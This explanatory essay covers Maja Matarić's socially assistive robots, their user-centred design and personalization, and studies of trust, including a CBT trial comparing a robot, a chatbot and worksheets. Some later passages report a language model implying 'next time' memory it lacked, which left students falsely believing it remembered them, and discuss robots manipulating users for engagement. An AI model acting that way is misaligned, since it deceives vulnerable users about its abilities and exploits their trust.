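# Maja Matarić on human-centred design, personalization and trust in assistive robots

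## What does Matarić build, and how does she say it should be designed?

Maja Matarić is a roboticist at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. Her research group, the Interaction Lab, builds small tabletop robots that talk, nod and look at people. The robots coach people but do no physical work. They guide stroke patients through arm exercises, help autistic children practise eye contact and taking turns, and lead anxious students through exercises a therapist might set as homework. Such machines are usually called socially assistive robots, a term Matarić helped to define.

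Matarić wrote *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* in 2005 with David Feil-Seifer, then her doctoral student. The paper placed the new field where two older ones overlap. Assistive robotics had mostly meant machines that touch people, such as powered wheelchairs or devices that move a patient's limbs. Socially interactive robotics meant robots that interact with people for the sake of the interaction. A socially assistive robot helps someone through social interaction, and has to produce measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning. That last condition is demanding because, as Feil-Seifer and Matarić warned, users may like a robot that does nothing for their rehabilitation, or dislike one that works.

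Their leading example was stroke. In constraint-induced therapy, which they counted among the most effective rehabilitation methods, a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened limb. The therapist never has to touch the patient, so in principle a robot that cannot touch anyone could do some of the coaching. The paper cites more than 730,000 strokes a year in the United States and a six-week course of therapy, which would come to over thirty million patient-days a year if every patient took the course. A robot that keeps its distance is also much less likely to hurt anyone, and researchers can test it sooner.

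Matarić's early research was on teams of robots that herded and flocked. In a California Science Center podcast interview recorded during the Covid-19 pandemic, she said that she changed direction when she had to explain to her first child what the robots were for. She then looked for something that imperfect robots could do for people within a few years. Unloading the car and making lunch, as a robot helper might in a film, was too hard, but robots could offer encouragement. Stroke patients, for example, have to do their exercises themselves for hours a day, and usually nobody can stay with them that long to keep them going.

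Matarić has taught at USC since 1997. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) says she co-founded the robot company Embodied in 2016, was its chief science officer until November 2018, and became a principal scientist at Google DeepMind in August 2023, on sabbatical from USC. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, which she co-wrote with Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), lists USC as every author's only affiliation, so she may since have left Google DeepMind.

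### Starting with the person who struggles

Matarić practises a form of human-centred design, which means designing around the needs of the intended users, consulting them from the start and observing them where they live. She first looks for where a person gets stuck, which she thinks engineers are bad at finding. In *Personalizing Interactions*, an interview about her career in Communications of the ACM, she gives the example of someone who is supposed to take medicine or do stroke exercises. The patient may remember what to do, but the exercises are dull and repetitive, other people may look down on the person doing them, and each session brings the illness back to mind. An engineer who sees this as a memory problem builds a reminder, which addresses none of these difficulties.

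Matarić thinks users should be involved early. She told the California Science Center that engineers, herself included, tend to build about three quarters of a system before checking it with the people it is for. By then, they may have built a machine for the wrong problem. She says her lab talks to users and their families "from day one", including families because everyone in a home has to live with the robot. Feil-Seifer and Matarić made a similar point about clinics in 2005. They wrote that a robot must suit both the patient and the staff, whose needs may conflict, and that people already providing care should be able to set it up, start it and stop it without an expert.

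The next step is to test the robot where people will use it. Wessling (2024), in *Maja Matarić’s work with socially assistive robotics earns her the Athena Lecturer*, quotes her as saying that the lab studies people almost entirely outside the laboratory, in nursing homes, stroke rehabilitation centres and the homes of families with autistic children. She calls this humbling and says it slows the work down. Users sometimes surprised the researchers. Early users tried to cheat or trick the robot, and in a later study an older participant agreed that the robot was cute but asked why it could not do as many things as an iPad.

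Matarić argues from experience for designing robots with their users. In these interviews she cites no comparison between a robot designed this way and a similar one designed without users, so it is hard to say how much the method adds. A known weakness of the method, found by her own lab, is that people do not always report accurately which robot they prefer. This is a reason to watch users as well as ask them.

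### Kiwi

Matarić's lab made Kiwi, a robot that looks like a stylized green bird, for autistic children and their families. Most of its features were chosen because of a particular worry about those users. Matarić explained the choices to the California Science Center.

Kiwi is a bird rather than a humanoid because many autistic people find dealing with other humans difficult, and a robot that closely resembled a human would present the same difficulty. But the child is supposed to learn skills to use with people, so the lab gave Kiwi a much simplified face with human-like eyes and expressions. A child could use it to practise reading an expression or noticing where someone is looking. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019) explains that the designers also kept the emotional displays simple because autistic children are often overwhelmed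 by sensory input. A simple face is easier to practise on, but it is also less like the faces the child will meet at school, so the practice may not carry over. Only a study of the children's behaviour with other people could show whether it does.

The face is on a screen because mechanical eyebrows and a mechanical mouth need many motors, which make a robot heavier, more expensive and potentially more dangerous. A mechanical face that is slightly wrong can also look creepy. Designers can easily redraw a face on a screen if, for example, a child finds the eyes off-putting.

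The robot Kiwi has no wings because children would have played with them. Matarić said wings would have been fun, but they would have distracted the child from the task. They would also have taught children that it is acceptable to go up to people they barely know and handle their arms.

The fabric covers a machine that the lab designed for general use and released publicly in December 2016. *SPRITE* (Short, Short and colleagues, 2020) describes a base about 30 cm tall with six motors, which move a platform about 5 cm in any direction and tilt it by up to about 45 degrees, enough for the robot to nod, lean and look around. A bracket on the platform holds a mobile phone that displays the face. The software models the eyes as spheres, so the robot can keep its gaze on a point in the room while its body moves. A separate computer does the processing, and the power supply has an emergency stop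 button. The parts cost just under $1,500.

The same base can become different characters. The lab has dressed it as a dragon called Chili, and other researchers can put it in a hooded sweatshirt made for a two-year-old. This flexibility was an original design goal, because a robot that delights children may not appeal to older adults. Short and colleagues say they based their design goals on the lab's earlier work with several groups of users, then asked people about the robot in pilot studies. Participants found it attractive and unthreatening, and many of those asked about having one at home wanted to customize its appearance. The paper does not say how many people took part, so these results are encouraging but only weak evidence for the design.

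### Blossom

People who want to customize their robot can do so with Blossom, which originated in Guy Hoffman's laboratory at Cornell University. Matarić's group reworked the structure so that anyone with a 3D printer could make it, and added patterns for covers that the owner can sew or crochet. The designs are open source, so others are free to use and alter them. Blossom is simpler than Kiwi, with four directions of movement and no screen. Much of its character comes from its soft cover and ears.

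Low price is a large part of the reason for building Blossom. Matarić told Communications of the ACM that the biggest unsolved problem in her field is access, because she cannot buy an affordable, safe robot of the type she needs. She put the cost of building a Blossom at perhaps $230. *Introducing M* (2026), a paper on a rival open-source robot, lists the original Cornell design at $250, which is hard to reconcile with her description of the lab's version as much cheaper. Kian and colleagues put their own Blossom at about $400. Its small Raspberry Pi computer, portable battery and wireless speaker may explain some of the difference. It also relies on a laptop, which no one includes in the price. Even so, Blossom costs a fraction of what SPRITE does, and a lab can afford to lend out several.

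In one early use, Amy O'Connell, a doctoral student in the lab, made Blossom into a study companion for students with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Many adults with ADHD find it easier to start a dull task when someone else is in the room, even if that person says nothing. O'Connell, who was herself diagnosed at 22, programmed a crocheted Blossom to behave roughly like a quiet companion, appearing to breathe, shifting about and occasionally looking around. According to *Small Ally, Big Impact* (2023), an article from USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, she placed it in the dormitory rooms of 11 students for two weeks, along with a tablet and a timer. All of them said they liked studying with it, and they reported finding it easier to begin and to stay focused. Because the study had only 11 volunteers and nobody used the timer alone for comparison,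 it is better evidence of whether students will accept such a robot than of how much work they got done.

The lab's newer Blossom system guides students with anxiety through homework from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Kian and colleagues held design sessions with fifteen students who reported raised anxiety and fifteen therapists who use CBT. Groups of up to four met the robot, watched it run one or two exercises, such as breathing, and then discussed what they would want from it.

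Movement made Blossom seem alive to participants, but constant movement and motor noise annoyed them. Some liked the lights and more expressive gestures, while others found them distracting. The team reduced the robot's swivelling and let users set how expressive its movements were, the colour of its ears, the volume and which of three voices they heard. Because people wanted to pet the robot, the team made it lean towards the hand. Some participants found the scripted replies stiff but still wanted the conversation to stay on the exercise. The team rewrote its instructions to the large language model (an AI system trained on text that can hold an open conversation) that produced the dialogue, so that its answers became shorter and more natural and returned to the exercise after a digression.

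The team postponed or refused other requests. Participants suggested making Blossom warm and heavy, like something one might hold for comfort, and the team put that off. Some wanted to use the system on their phones, but the researchers refused because phones could not reliably supply the steady webcam recordings the study needed. Putting the study's needs ahead of the users' is understandable in a research project, but it still departs from the ideal. The sessions had also shown that some people would rather talk to Blossom than type, while others valued typing because it gave them time to think. The version that went into testing accepted only typed text. When 103 students tried it in the laboratory, a recurring suggestion was to let them speak to the robot, which a later version allowed.

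These participants also came in after the first day, when there was already an early version of a working system for them to react to. Kian and colleagues note that an earlier project, which also paired a cheap robot with the user's laptop, did not revise its design in response to user feedback. Matarić's sequence is better read as a standard the field is trying to meet than as a description of every project.

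### Why have a body at all?

In 2005, Feil-Seifer and Matarić asked whether a computer or a handheld organizer would do just as well as a robot that only talks and gestures. Their answer was based on embodiment, which means having a physical body in the room rather than appearing only on a screen. People readily see goals and intentions in even very simple things that move. They expected this to help hold a user's attention, but said nobody had yet worked out how it translated into measurable results in therapy or learning.

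Matarić has since grown more confident that a robot's body matters. The abstract of her talk *Human-Machine Interaction Methods for Socially Assistive Robotics* (2013) describes the physical body as central to the field's effectiveness. In the Communications of the ACM interview she goes further and says there is "very clear evidence" that a body is fundamental to improving engagement (how far a user attends and responds to the robot and the task) and outcomes. She accepts that on-screen agents can be useful, but thinks they are mostly worse than physical robots. Her explanation is that humans are social animals, and that a physical creature nearby, whether a person, a pet or a robot, engages more of the brain than a picture does. This is also why Kiwi is a physical robot rather than a bird in an app.

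The claim covers both engagement and outcomes, and the part about outcomes is much harder to establish, because people may look at a robot longer, enjoy it more and do more of what it asks without getting any better. The lab's designs also make the robot's effect hard to isolate, because they seldom consist of a robot alone. In the CBT system, the laptop shows the instructions, takes the student's answers and controls the order of the session, while Blossom speaks and moves at set points. If a student feels calmer afterwards, the cause may be the robot or the breathing exercise. Testing the robot's effect requires giving people the same exercises and the same words with and without it. Matarić's group has tried something close to this in college dormitories, where some students did therapy exercises with a chatbot and others with a robot running on the same language model.

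## How can a robot adapt to one person over weeks?

Matarić told Communications of the ACM that "personalization is why these interventions work." Personalization here means changing what the robot does to suit one user, and continuing to change it as that user changes. In physical health, she says, a lot depends on a person's state on a given day. She sees no reason why behaviour should be simpler, so a robot has to find out what someone needs at that moment instead of reading out a fixed list of steps.

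This strong causal claim credits the adaptation, and not only the exercises or the company, with a robot's benefits. A direct test would give two groups the same robot and exercises, but let the robot adapt to the people in only one group. Matarić's lab has worked on personalization for nearly twenty years, but its month-long study of autistic children did not make that comparison.

### Matching personalities

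The lab's early work fitted the robot to the user's personality. Matarić told the California Science Center that extroversion shows in things one can measure and program, such as the speed and pitch of someone's speech, how much they move and how close they come. Tapus and Matarić (2007), in *Socially Assistive Robots*, used such features to make one robot seem either extroverted or introverted. The extroverted version spoke loudly at a high pitch and challenged people to concentrate, while the introverted version spoke quietly at a low pitch and reassured them. Nineteen people (12 extroverts and 7 introverts, according to a personality test) tried both versions. They did tasks borrowed from stroke rehabilitation, such as lifting books onto a shelf, and could stop whenever they liked.

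Extroverts stayed 8.1 minutes on average with the extroverted robot and 5.2 with the introverted one. Introverts stayed 7.4 minutes with the introverted robot and 6.1 with the extroverted one. These times are a little unreliable, because the speech recognition sometimes mistook breathing or background noise for the word "stop" and ended a session early. The extroverted robot was always the challenging one, so extroverts may have liked being challenged and not cared whether the robot resembled them.

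Matarić says that people in this study reported liking both robots equally, but the time they spent with each showed that they preferred the one more like themselves. The paper gives no figures for stated preference, but it does report whether people noticed the resemblance. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the robot's personality was a lot like their own, extroverts gave the extroverted robot 4.9 and the introverted one 3.2, and introverts also rated the matching robot higher. These ratings are compatible with Matarić's account, since people can notice a resemblance without stating a preference. If she remembers correctly, a robot cannot rely on questionnaires alone for its user model (its stored estimate of a person's skill, preferences or state), because someone who honestly reports no preference may still leave the less similar robot minutes earlier.

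Tapus and Matarić also let the robot adjust itself during a session. Twelve people, none of them stroke patients, moved pencils from one bin to another for up to 15 minutes. The robot used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. The reward was the number of exercises the person had done in the last 15 seconds. When it fell below seven, the robot tried small changes to its distance, its speed and its style of talking, and kept those that went with more exercises. After ten minutes the threshold dropped to six, because people tire. The robot usually arrived at the style that participants later said they preferred. But there were more combinations of settings than it could try in 15 minutes, and the researchers expected the search to take several sessions with real patients.

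### A month with Kiwi

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, a 2019 study that Matarić led, Caitlyn Clabaugh, Kartik Mahajan and colleagues put Kiwi, the green bird, into the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7 for at least 30 days, and 41 on average. Each child played space-themed maths games on a touchscreen beside the robot. No researcher operated it. Families turned it on when they wanted, and the team encouraged them to aim for five sessions a week.

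The team divided everything the robot did into five kinds of action. In a disclosure, Kiwi told the child something about itself, for instance that it needed help to reach a certain planet. In the promise that followed, it said they would get there if they finished the day's games. An instruction set a task, such as putting five energy crystals into a box. Feedback was a hint after a mistake, and an inquiry, which came at the end, was a question about the child's day. Each kind had its own small program, and a higher-level controller decided which one was active. In this study the controller ran them in order, and only the instruction and feedback programs adapted to the child. Splitting the work up kept the learning manageable, because the program that set a game's difficulty didn't have to account for everything else Kiwi might say.

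The paper reports ten games, although it lists only nine, each with five levels of challenge. The system picked a game at random and chose the level using Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for every choice in every situation. Ten games at five levels required 50 scores. After each game, the system moved the relevant score towards the reward it had just received, and over time it favoured the levels with higher scores. Its starting estimate of how well a child would do came from data on 31 typically developing preschool children.

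The reward for challenge depended on the level *c* and the number of mistakes *m*:

*R* = *c* if *m* ≤ 5, and *R* = −*c* if *m* > 5.

A level 4 game earns the program +4 if the child makes three mistakes and −4 if the child makes six. At any given level, all games with five or fewer mistakes earn the same reward, so the scoring favours hard levels that the child can usually get through. If the child has a probability *p* of staying within five mistakes at level *c*, the average reward is *c*(2*p* − 1). For a child who gets through 95% of level 3 games and 70% of level 5 games, the average is 2.7 at level 3 and 2.0 at level 5, so the program should favour level 3. The team wanted tasks to contain something new, but no more than the child could take in.

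Feedback had its own reward. The lightest of four hints merely restated the goal, while the heaviest counted the crystals in the box and told the child how many more to add. After a sixth mistake, Kiwi suggested trying something else. With *f* for the level of the hint and *h* for the number of times the child asked for help, the reward was:

*R* = −*f* / (*m* + *h* + 1) + *B*, where *B* = 5 if *m* ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise.

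After one mistake and no requests for help, the lightest hint earns a reward of 4.5 and the heaviest 3, which encourages the program to give no more help than the child needs. After five mistakes the gap narrows to about 4.8 against 4.3, so heavy help reduces the reward less when a child is struggling. Oddly, for any given hint, each extra mistake slightly raises the reward, until the sixth removes the bonus. The researchers also plot this reward on a scale from 0 to 1, which the formula does not produce, so the published description must leave out a step.

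The challenge levels took more than 100 games to begin to settle. Clabaugh and colleagues put this at about ten sessions. The average child had about fourteen, so the robot would have spent most of the month finding the right level. But they also report an average of about 300 games per child, which would mean it spent only the first third of the month doing so. The hints adapted faster, within 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

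Only seven children had good enough recordings for the team to measure engagement. They were engaged 65% of the time on average, with no rise or fall over the month, which is encouraging because the novelty could easily have worn off by then. They paid attention about 70% of the time if Kiwi had spoken in the last minute, and less than half the time if it had been silent longer.

A psychologist gave the children two parts of a standard maths test at the beginning and end of the study. Average scores rose by 7.0 points in numerical operations and 7.1 in maths reasoning. The average gain was roughly half the typical spread of scores (effect size *d* of about 0.54). Everyone who took both tests improved.

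### Did the adapting cause the gains?

The study had no control group, so we cannot know how much the children would have improved without Kiwi. All of them were in full-time educational and therapeutic programmes. The games were based on the skills in the test, and the children took that test twice within a few weeks. The researchers also report long-term retention, but they gave the second test at the end of the robot's stay, not months later.

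Clabaugh and colleagues defend the design by arguing that autism varies too much from child to child for ordinary group comparisons, so researchers commonly treat each child as a separate case. That is a fair reason to avoid comparing small groups, but a study could still compare each child with himself or herself, for example by letting the robot adapt in some weeks and choose levels at random in others.

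The children gained whether or not the system had adapted to them, which is a more serious problem for Matarić's claim. The first two families had the robot before the system was fully developed, and those children's scores rose too. The child who played the fewest games made below-average gains, but that child also got less practice at maths.

Among the seven children, those suited to easier games were less engaged, with a correlation of 0.84. The researchers suspect that slow adaptation was the cause, because these children were given many games that were too hard before the level came down. If so, faster personalization might have helped them. But children who find maths difficult may enjoy maths games less at any level, and seven children are too few to separate the two explanations.

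Q-learning may not have been the best method either. The paper describes an earlier month-long study in which Scassellati and colleagues adjusted the difficulty using fixed thresholds, and autistic children became better at paying attention with adults. A rule like that does not need 100 games to start working, and the Kiwi study did not compare it with Q-learning. No method can go beyond the choices its designers provide, either. One of the older children found even the hardest games too easy and gave the robot the lowest rating for adaptability.

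### Quicker ways to learn about a person

One way to speed up adaptation is to look for groups of people who react alike. Dennler, Yunis and colleagues (2021), in *Personalizing User Engagement Dynamics in a Non-Verbal Communication Game for Cerebral Palsy*, studied ten people aged 9 to 22. A robot tried to guess a number, and the participants answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down while wearing a powered support on one hand. After each answer, the robot asked for a clearer gesture, encouraged the player or praised a particularly good gesture. The researchers calculated how likely each person was to be engaged after each type of response. Seven people responded better to encouragement and three to praise. Age, gender and handedness did not predict a person's group.

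A robot that only has to work out which of two groups someone belongs to should need far fewer attempts than one that starts with no information about them. The benefit is still hypothetical because the personalized models improved engagement only in simulation, and simulated people react only in the ways researchers programmed.

The same study gives another reason to be cautious about questionnaires, because participants' ratings did not predict their choices. They rated the robot as more enjoyable and better company than a screen with the same face and voice. But when they could choose another game with either, five picked the screen, one picked the robot and four stopped. The choice is weak evidence against the robot, since some participants were tired or did not want to make the experimenter swap the equipment back.

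The lab's more recent work is about learning how people want a robot to look, sound and move. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) give the example of a robot that finds lost things around the house. A dog owner might like it to bark when it finds something, while someone else would rather hear a chime. The researchers asked 25 people to design signals for such a robot from a library of thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. They then trained a program to treat the options a person had tried as similar to each other and different from the ones that person had ignored. This taught the program which differences between behaviours matter to people. When 42 new people taught a robot their preferences, it needed fewer answers using what the program had learned than using descriptions built from the robot's behaviour alone.

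In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) have users rank a few behaviours at a time. After each ranking, the program estimates how much the user cares about each feature and offers a new set. One existing method picks the set whose ranking would improve the estimate most, which means behaviours that the user would like about equally according to the current estimate. These may not be good behaviours, so the user may see no improvement even as the estimate gets better. Another method offers variations on the best behaviour so far, which do improve but soon look too similar to rank. The new method generates many variations, sorts them into clusters and shows the middle of each cluster, so that the options are good and easy to tell apart.

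In simulations with 32 features, the program's estimate matched the user's true preferences with an average score of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. The older methods scored 0.46 and 0.37. With only four features, the method designed to get the most informative ranking was more accurate than the new one, scoring 0.93 to its 0.88. The new method offered better behaviours in both cases. People who taught real robots, including a Blossom learning expressive gestures, also preferred it.

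Matarić's claim about what makes an intervention work has to be tested in clinical trials, because the findings above cover only what people like. One trial now under way also tests personalization.

Someone had to write each of Kiwi's hints in advance. With large language models, Matarić says, researchers no longer have to write dialogue trees, the branching scripts that set out every possible reply. From the first session, a language model can respond to what a student has just said, which is close to her idea of finding out what someone needs right now. To adapt over weeks, though, the system still has to store something about the person and use it next time. It is also much harder to check how a language model uses that information than to check a table of 50 scores.

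Some researchers are moving to models that process speech directly. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025) cites a four-week study by Spitale and colleagues in which a robot's adaptive coaching improved engagement and well-being. That result fits Matarić's view, though a stricter test would compare adaptive coaching with equally good coaching that did not adapt.

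### The risks of a detailed user model

Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, argue that personalization can harm the people it is meant to help. They draw on published research and debates among sixteen experts, but much of the harm they discuss is possible rather than measured. They accept that personalization has benefits but suspect that robotics researchers look for benefits more often than for risks.

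They worry that a robot's model of a user can become self-confirming. If a robot decides early on that a child is bad at maths and offers only easy games, it will never see the child manage a hard one. It could offer harder games from time to time, but hard games may be what put off the weaker children in the Kiwi study.

They also worry that people may lose skills or confidence if a robot helps too much. The usual measures could miss this because an easier session looks like a success. The Kiwi team addressed this well with a feedback reward that penalized the program for every increase in help, a penalty missing from a robot that aims only to keep someone engaged.

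Manipulation is harder to prevent through design. Andriella and colleagues define it as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them, mainly for the benefit of the system or its designers. They think influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is open and leaves room to refuse. A model of which kind of praise regains a particular person's attention could help a stroke patient finish a dull set of exercises, but it could also keep that patient talking to a product for longer than is good for them. Some studies have found robots more persuasive than computers, so the physical presence that Matarić values could increase the risk of manipulation.

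Richer sensing can improve personalization, but it also exposes more of the user's life. Andriella and colleagues add that old records can keep a robot relying on an outdated picture of the user, and suggest that it should forget some of what it has stored. In the Communications of the ACM interview, Matarić lists making agents "privacy-protective" among the hard open questions, but she does not say how to do it.

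Her lab's study suggests that what a robot needs to record about a person depends on what it adapts to. The Kiwi system recorded children at home with two cameras, but its reward functions used only the games, levels, hints, mistakes and requests for help. The researchers needed the video to measure engagement. A robot could therefore choose a suitable maths game without keeping any pictures of the child. But to remember what an anxious student said last week, it would probably have to keep some record of the conversation.

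## What would make such a robot worth trusting?

Matarić thinks trust is easy to win. She told Wessling in 2024 that people hand their data to machines all the time, and that this readiness to trust them could be dangerous. Her test is whether a machine can keep that trust by doing something useful for a person's health, well-being or education.

The test is stricter than asking whether people like a robot, but a robot could pass it and still mislead its users. Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2011), in *Ethical Principles for Socially Assistive Robotics*, had used a broader standard based on four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting people's own decisions), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). They warned that users may become attached to a robot and suffer when someone takes it away. They also argued that a user who overestimates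 a robot's intelligence is deceived, even if nobody intended the deception.

### Trusting a robot too much

Matarić's Wall Street Journal essay, *The Key To Building Robots People Can Relate To* (2019), is mostly about how to make people want a robot in their lives. She writes that users notice whenever a robot doesn't match what its looks, voice or advertising led them to expect, and often reject it as a result. When her lab gave a robot Frank Sinatra's voice, even people with advanced Alzheimer's disease could tell something was wrong. They found the robot endearing once it had a researcher's bad singing voice instead.

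Admitting a fault can also help. While one robot was working with stroke patients, the motor in its mouth broke, and the robot apologized that its mouth wasn't working that day. Patients said things like "That's OK, my arm doesn't work either", and were more forgiving of its later mistakes. The apology was truthful, but patients who forgive a likeable robot's mistakes may also forgive bad advice.

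Researchers say people overtrust a machine when they rely on it more than its abilities or its maker's conduct justify. In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people through a building, then staged a fire with smoke and alarms. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

That result supports Matarić's view that trust comes easily, but it also complicates her test. If people keep trusting a robot they have just watched fail, their trust is no evidence that it helps them, so researchers have to measure the benefit separately. But a fire is unusual, and people may give up on a bad coach more readily over several weeks.

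### A robot, a chatbot and a worksheet

To measure the benefit of a robot that guided students through CBT exercises, Matarić's lab compared it with two cheaper methods over 15 days (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024, *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*). The final version of the paper came out in 2026, but the study used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that is now very old.

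Of the 38 students who finished, 14 had a Blossom robot that spoke the model's replies aloud, 12 used a text chatbot running on the same model, and 12 filled in worksheets on a web page. All typed their answers. Each day they chose an exercise in either questioning unhelpful thoughts or finding ways to cope with a problem. The exercises were required for eight days and optional for the next seven, and students received $150 even if they skipped the optional ones.

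The researchers measured general psychological distress with a 45-item questionnaire on days 1, 8 and 15. Before and after each session, students also answered 29 questions about anxiety. Higher scores are worse on both measures.

| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Average distress on day 1 | 67.4 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Average fall in distress by day 15 | 8.8 | about 1.7 | 17.8 |
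| Average anxiety before the first session | 66.4 | 46.8 | 59.9 |
| Compulsory days with a significant fall in anxiety | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average days of optional use | 2.1 of 7 | 3.7 of 7 | 1.1 of 7 |

Distress fell significantly in the robot group, from 67.4 to 58.6, and in the worksheet group, from 64.1 to 46.3. The effect size, here the average fall relative to how much the change varied between students, was 0.60 for the robot and 1.22 for worksheets. Distress did not change significantly in the chatbot group. The paper does not give that group's average change, but the midpoint of the reported range is a fall of 1.7 points.

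Matarić told Communications of the ACM that students used both the chatbot and the robot, but "only the students who used the robot" measurably reduced their distress. She was comparing robots with screens, and her statement matches the reported results for those two groups. But the interview leaves out the worksheet group, which used the simplest method and improved most.

The results are also weak evidence that the robot worked better than the chatbot. A change usually counts as statistically significant if there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing one at least that large when the true average change was zero. For the robot group, that chance was 4.2%, just under the threshold. The chatbot group's change was not significant, but that doesn't show the chatbot had no effect. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true changes that fit the data, ran from an 11.3-point rise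 in distress to a 14.6-point fall. The robot group's 8.8-point fall is well inside that range.

Judging whether the robot did better than the chatbot requires a direct comparison of the two groups' changes. The paper reports no such test for distress, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Distress fell about 7 points further with the robot than with the chatbot, with a 95% interval from about 8 points in the chatbot's favour to 22 in the robot's. It fell about 9 points further with worksheets than with the robot, with an interval from 3 points in the robot's favour to 21 in the worksheets'. Both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish whether the robot was better than the chatbot or whether worksheets were better than the robot.

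The chatbot group also had less room to improve, because its distress score started 14 points below the robot group's, a gap larger than the robot group's whole improvement. Kian and colleagues think differences at the start are unlikely to explain the results, because the groups' distress scores did not differ significantly on day 1. But with so few students, even a large difference may not be statistically significant. People with unusually high scores also tend to score closer to the average the next time, whatever they do in between.

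### Feeling better after a session

Anxiety scores fell significantly on five days with the robot and only two with the chatbot, but the chatbot group began significantly less anxious and soon had little room to improve. Before the session on day 7, half of the chatbot students scored 32 or less. The lowest possible total is 29 if the 29 questions were scored in the usual way, from 1 to 5 each.

Kian and colleagues offer two explanations for the robot's five days. It may have been better at calming people, or it may have made them more anxious beforehand, leaving more anxiety to relieve. Students did say in interviews they had been nervous about using the robot on the first day.

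The paper's mixed-effects model gives a fairer comparison. It uses 297 sessions, accounts for each student contributing several, and adjusts for how anxious the student was beforehand. For a student with average anxiety, scores after a session were 6.26 points lower with the robot than with worksheets, and 6.74 points lower with the chatbot. These two differences are nearly equal, so there is no sign here that the robot's body added to the immediate relief.

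Both agents' advantage over worksheets grew by about 0.4 points for every extra point of a student's average anxiety before sessions. By the same calculation, the robot's advantage would disappear for a student about 14 points less anxious than average. An agent that talks back may therefore be most useful to the people who most need calming, whether or not it has a body.

Students did not use the robot significantly more or less than the other methods when the exercises became optional. The chatbot had the highest average, at 3.7 days. Some students said seeing the robot on the desk reminded them to do the exercises, but this did not measurably increase use.

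Kian and colleagues call it a paradox that worksheets, the least flexible method, brought the greatest improvement over two weeks. They suggest that worksheets demand more thought, which may bring no immediate relief but may teach lasting skills. They also warn that an exercise can feel effective at the time without doing much good later. This matters for Matarić's test because users are most likely to notice the relief they feel after a session. A student could reasonably come to trust the robot for making the evening easier, even though a worksheet would have done more to reduce the student's distress over the two weeks.

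The researchers call the study exploratory and list several weaknesses. The robot spoke and the chatbot did not, so voice alone might explain some of the difference between them. The language model often departed from the worksheet's structure, so the groups did not always do the same exercise. There was also no comparison group without exercises. The study took place at the end of the semester, when students' distress might have changed anyway.

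Matarić's confidence in physical robots is based on more than this one study. Kian and colleagues cite a 2019 review she wrote with Eric Deng and Bilge Mutlu as finding that robots outperform on-screen agents in many settings, particularly when the task depends on a relationship. This is a reason to expect a robot to help with therapy exercises, but the CBT study does not yet show that it helps more than a chatbot. Kian and colleagues call for larger and longer studies to confirm their preliminary results.

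### Confiding in a machine that forgets

A robot's body may have a clearer effect on what people are willing to tell it. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) analysed transcripts from 26 students, apparently from the same study. Fourteen had used the robot and 12 had used the chatbot. Four trained undergraduates labelled each reply for how intimate it was and whether the student was actively taking part. They agreed about 82% of the time.

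The share of replies to the robot that revealed intimate opinions, judgments or emotions rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last. With the chatbot, it fell from 20% to 12%. The share of active replies rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot. This time the researchers directly tested the difference between the groups' changes, and it was significant for both measures. They found no significant difference in how much students revealed about the plain facts of their lives.

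The comparison covers only the first and last days, and again the robot's voice may have mattered as much as its body. Still, it is better evidence for Matarić's view of embodiment than the distress scores. Kian and colleagues see the extra openness as a benefit, because people who talk honestly about their feelings tend to do better in therapy. But openness is not an improvement in health, and distress fell more in the worksheet group, which had no agent to confide in, than in the robot group.

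People who confide in a robot need to know what it will do with what they say. In the CBT study, neither the robot nor the chatbot used anything from earlier sessions. Yet the model sometimes produced lines such as "Let's talk about this next time", and some students came to believe that it remembered them. This mild form of overtrust could lead a student to leave out something important, thinking the robot already knew it.

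Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) discuss a British principle that robots should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that people should be able to see that robots are machines. They think the principle is a step in the right direction but leaves open what counts as deception and who is responsible for it. The false memory shows why those questions matter. Nobody designed it, and the students knew they were talking to a machine but were mistaken about what the machine could do.

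Many of the students wanted the agents to remember them, and the researchers recommend adding memory. That would make the promise of a next conversation true, but it would reduce privacy somewhat. Until then, the robot could tell people at the start of each session that it remembers nothing from the last one.

The robot's likeability may also have made its failings easier to overlook. Both agents used the same model to produce their words, and both gave generic advice and sometimes tried to end conversations too early, but students with the robot were much less critical of these problems. Matarić's stroke patients were similarly forgiving. This makes a robot more pleasant to use, but it also makes users' complaints a poor way to find out when its advice is bad.

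### Keeping the students safe

The researchers also used GPT-3.5 as a filter to check every reply before the student saw it. The filter received the conversation so far and the proposed reply, and was instructed to answer yes or no to whether the therapist's advice was problematic. The team wrote more than 200 examples of inappropriate replies and used them to choose the best wording for this instruction.

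This was a sensible precaution, but a model checking its own output may miss the same problems it missed when writing it. The paper's main text gives no error rate for the filter. The filter's question was also about bad advice, so a friendly promise to talk again next time would probably have passed. Two clinicians read about a tenth of the transcripts and found that the model generally kept to the aims of the exercises, though they had no fixed scoring guide.

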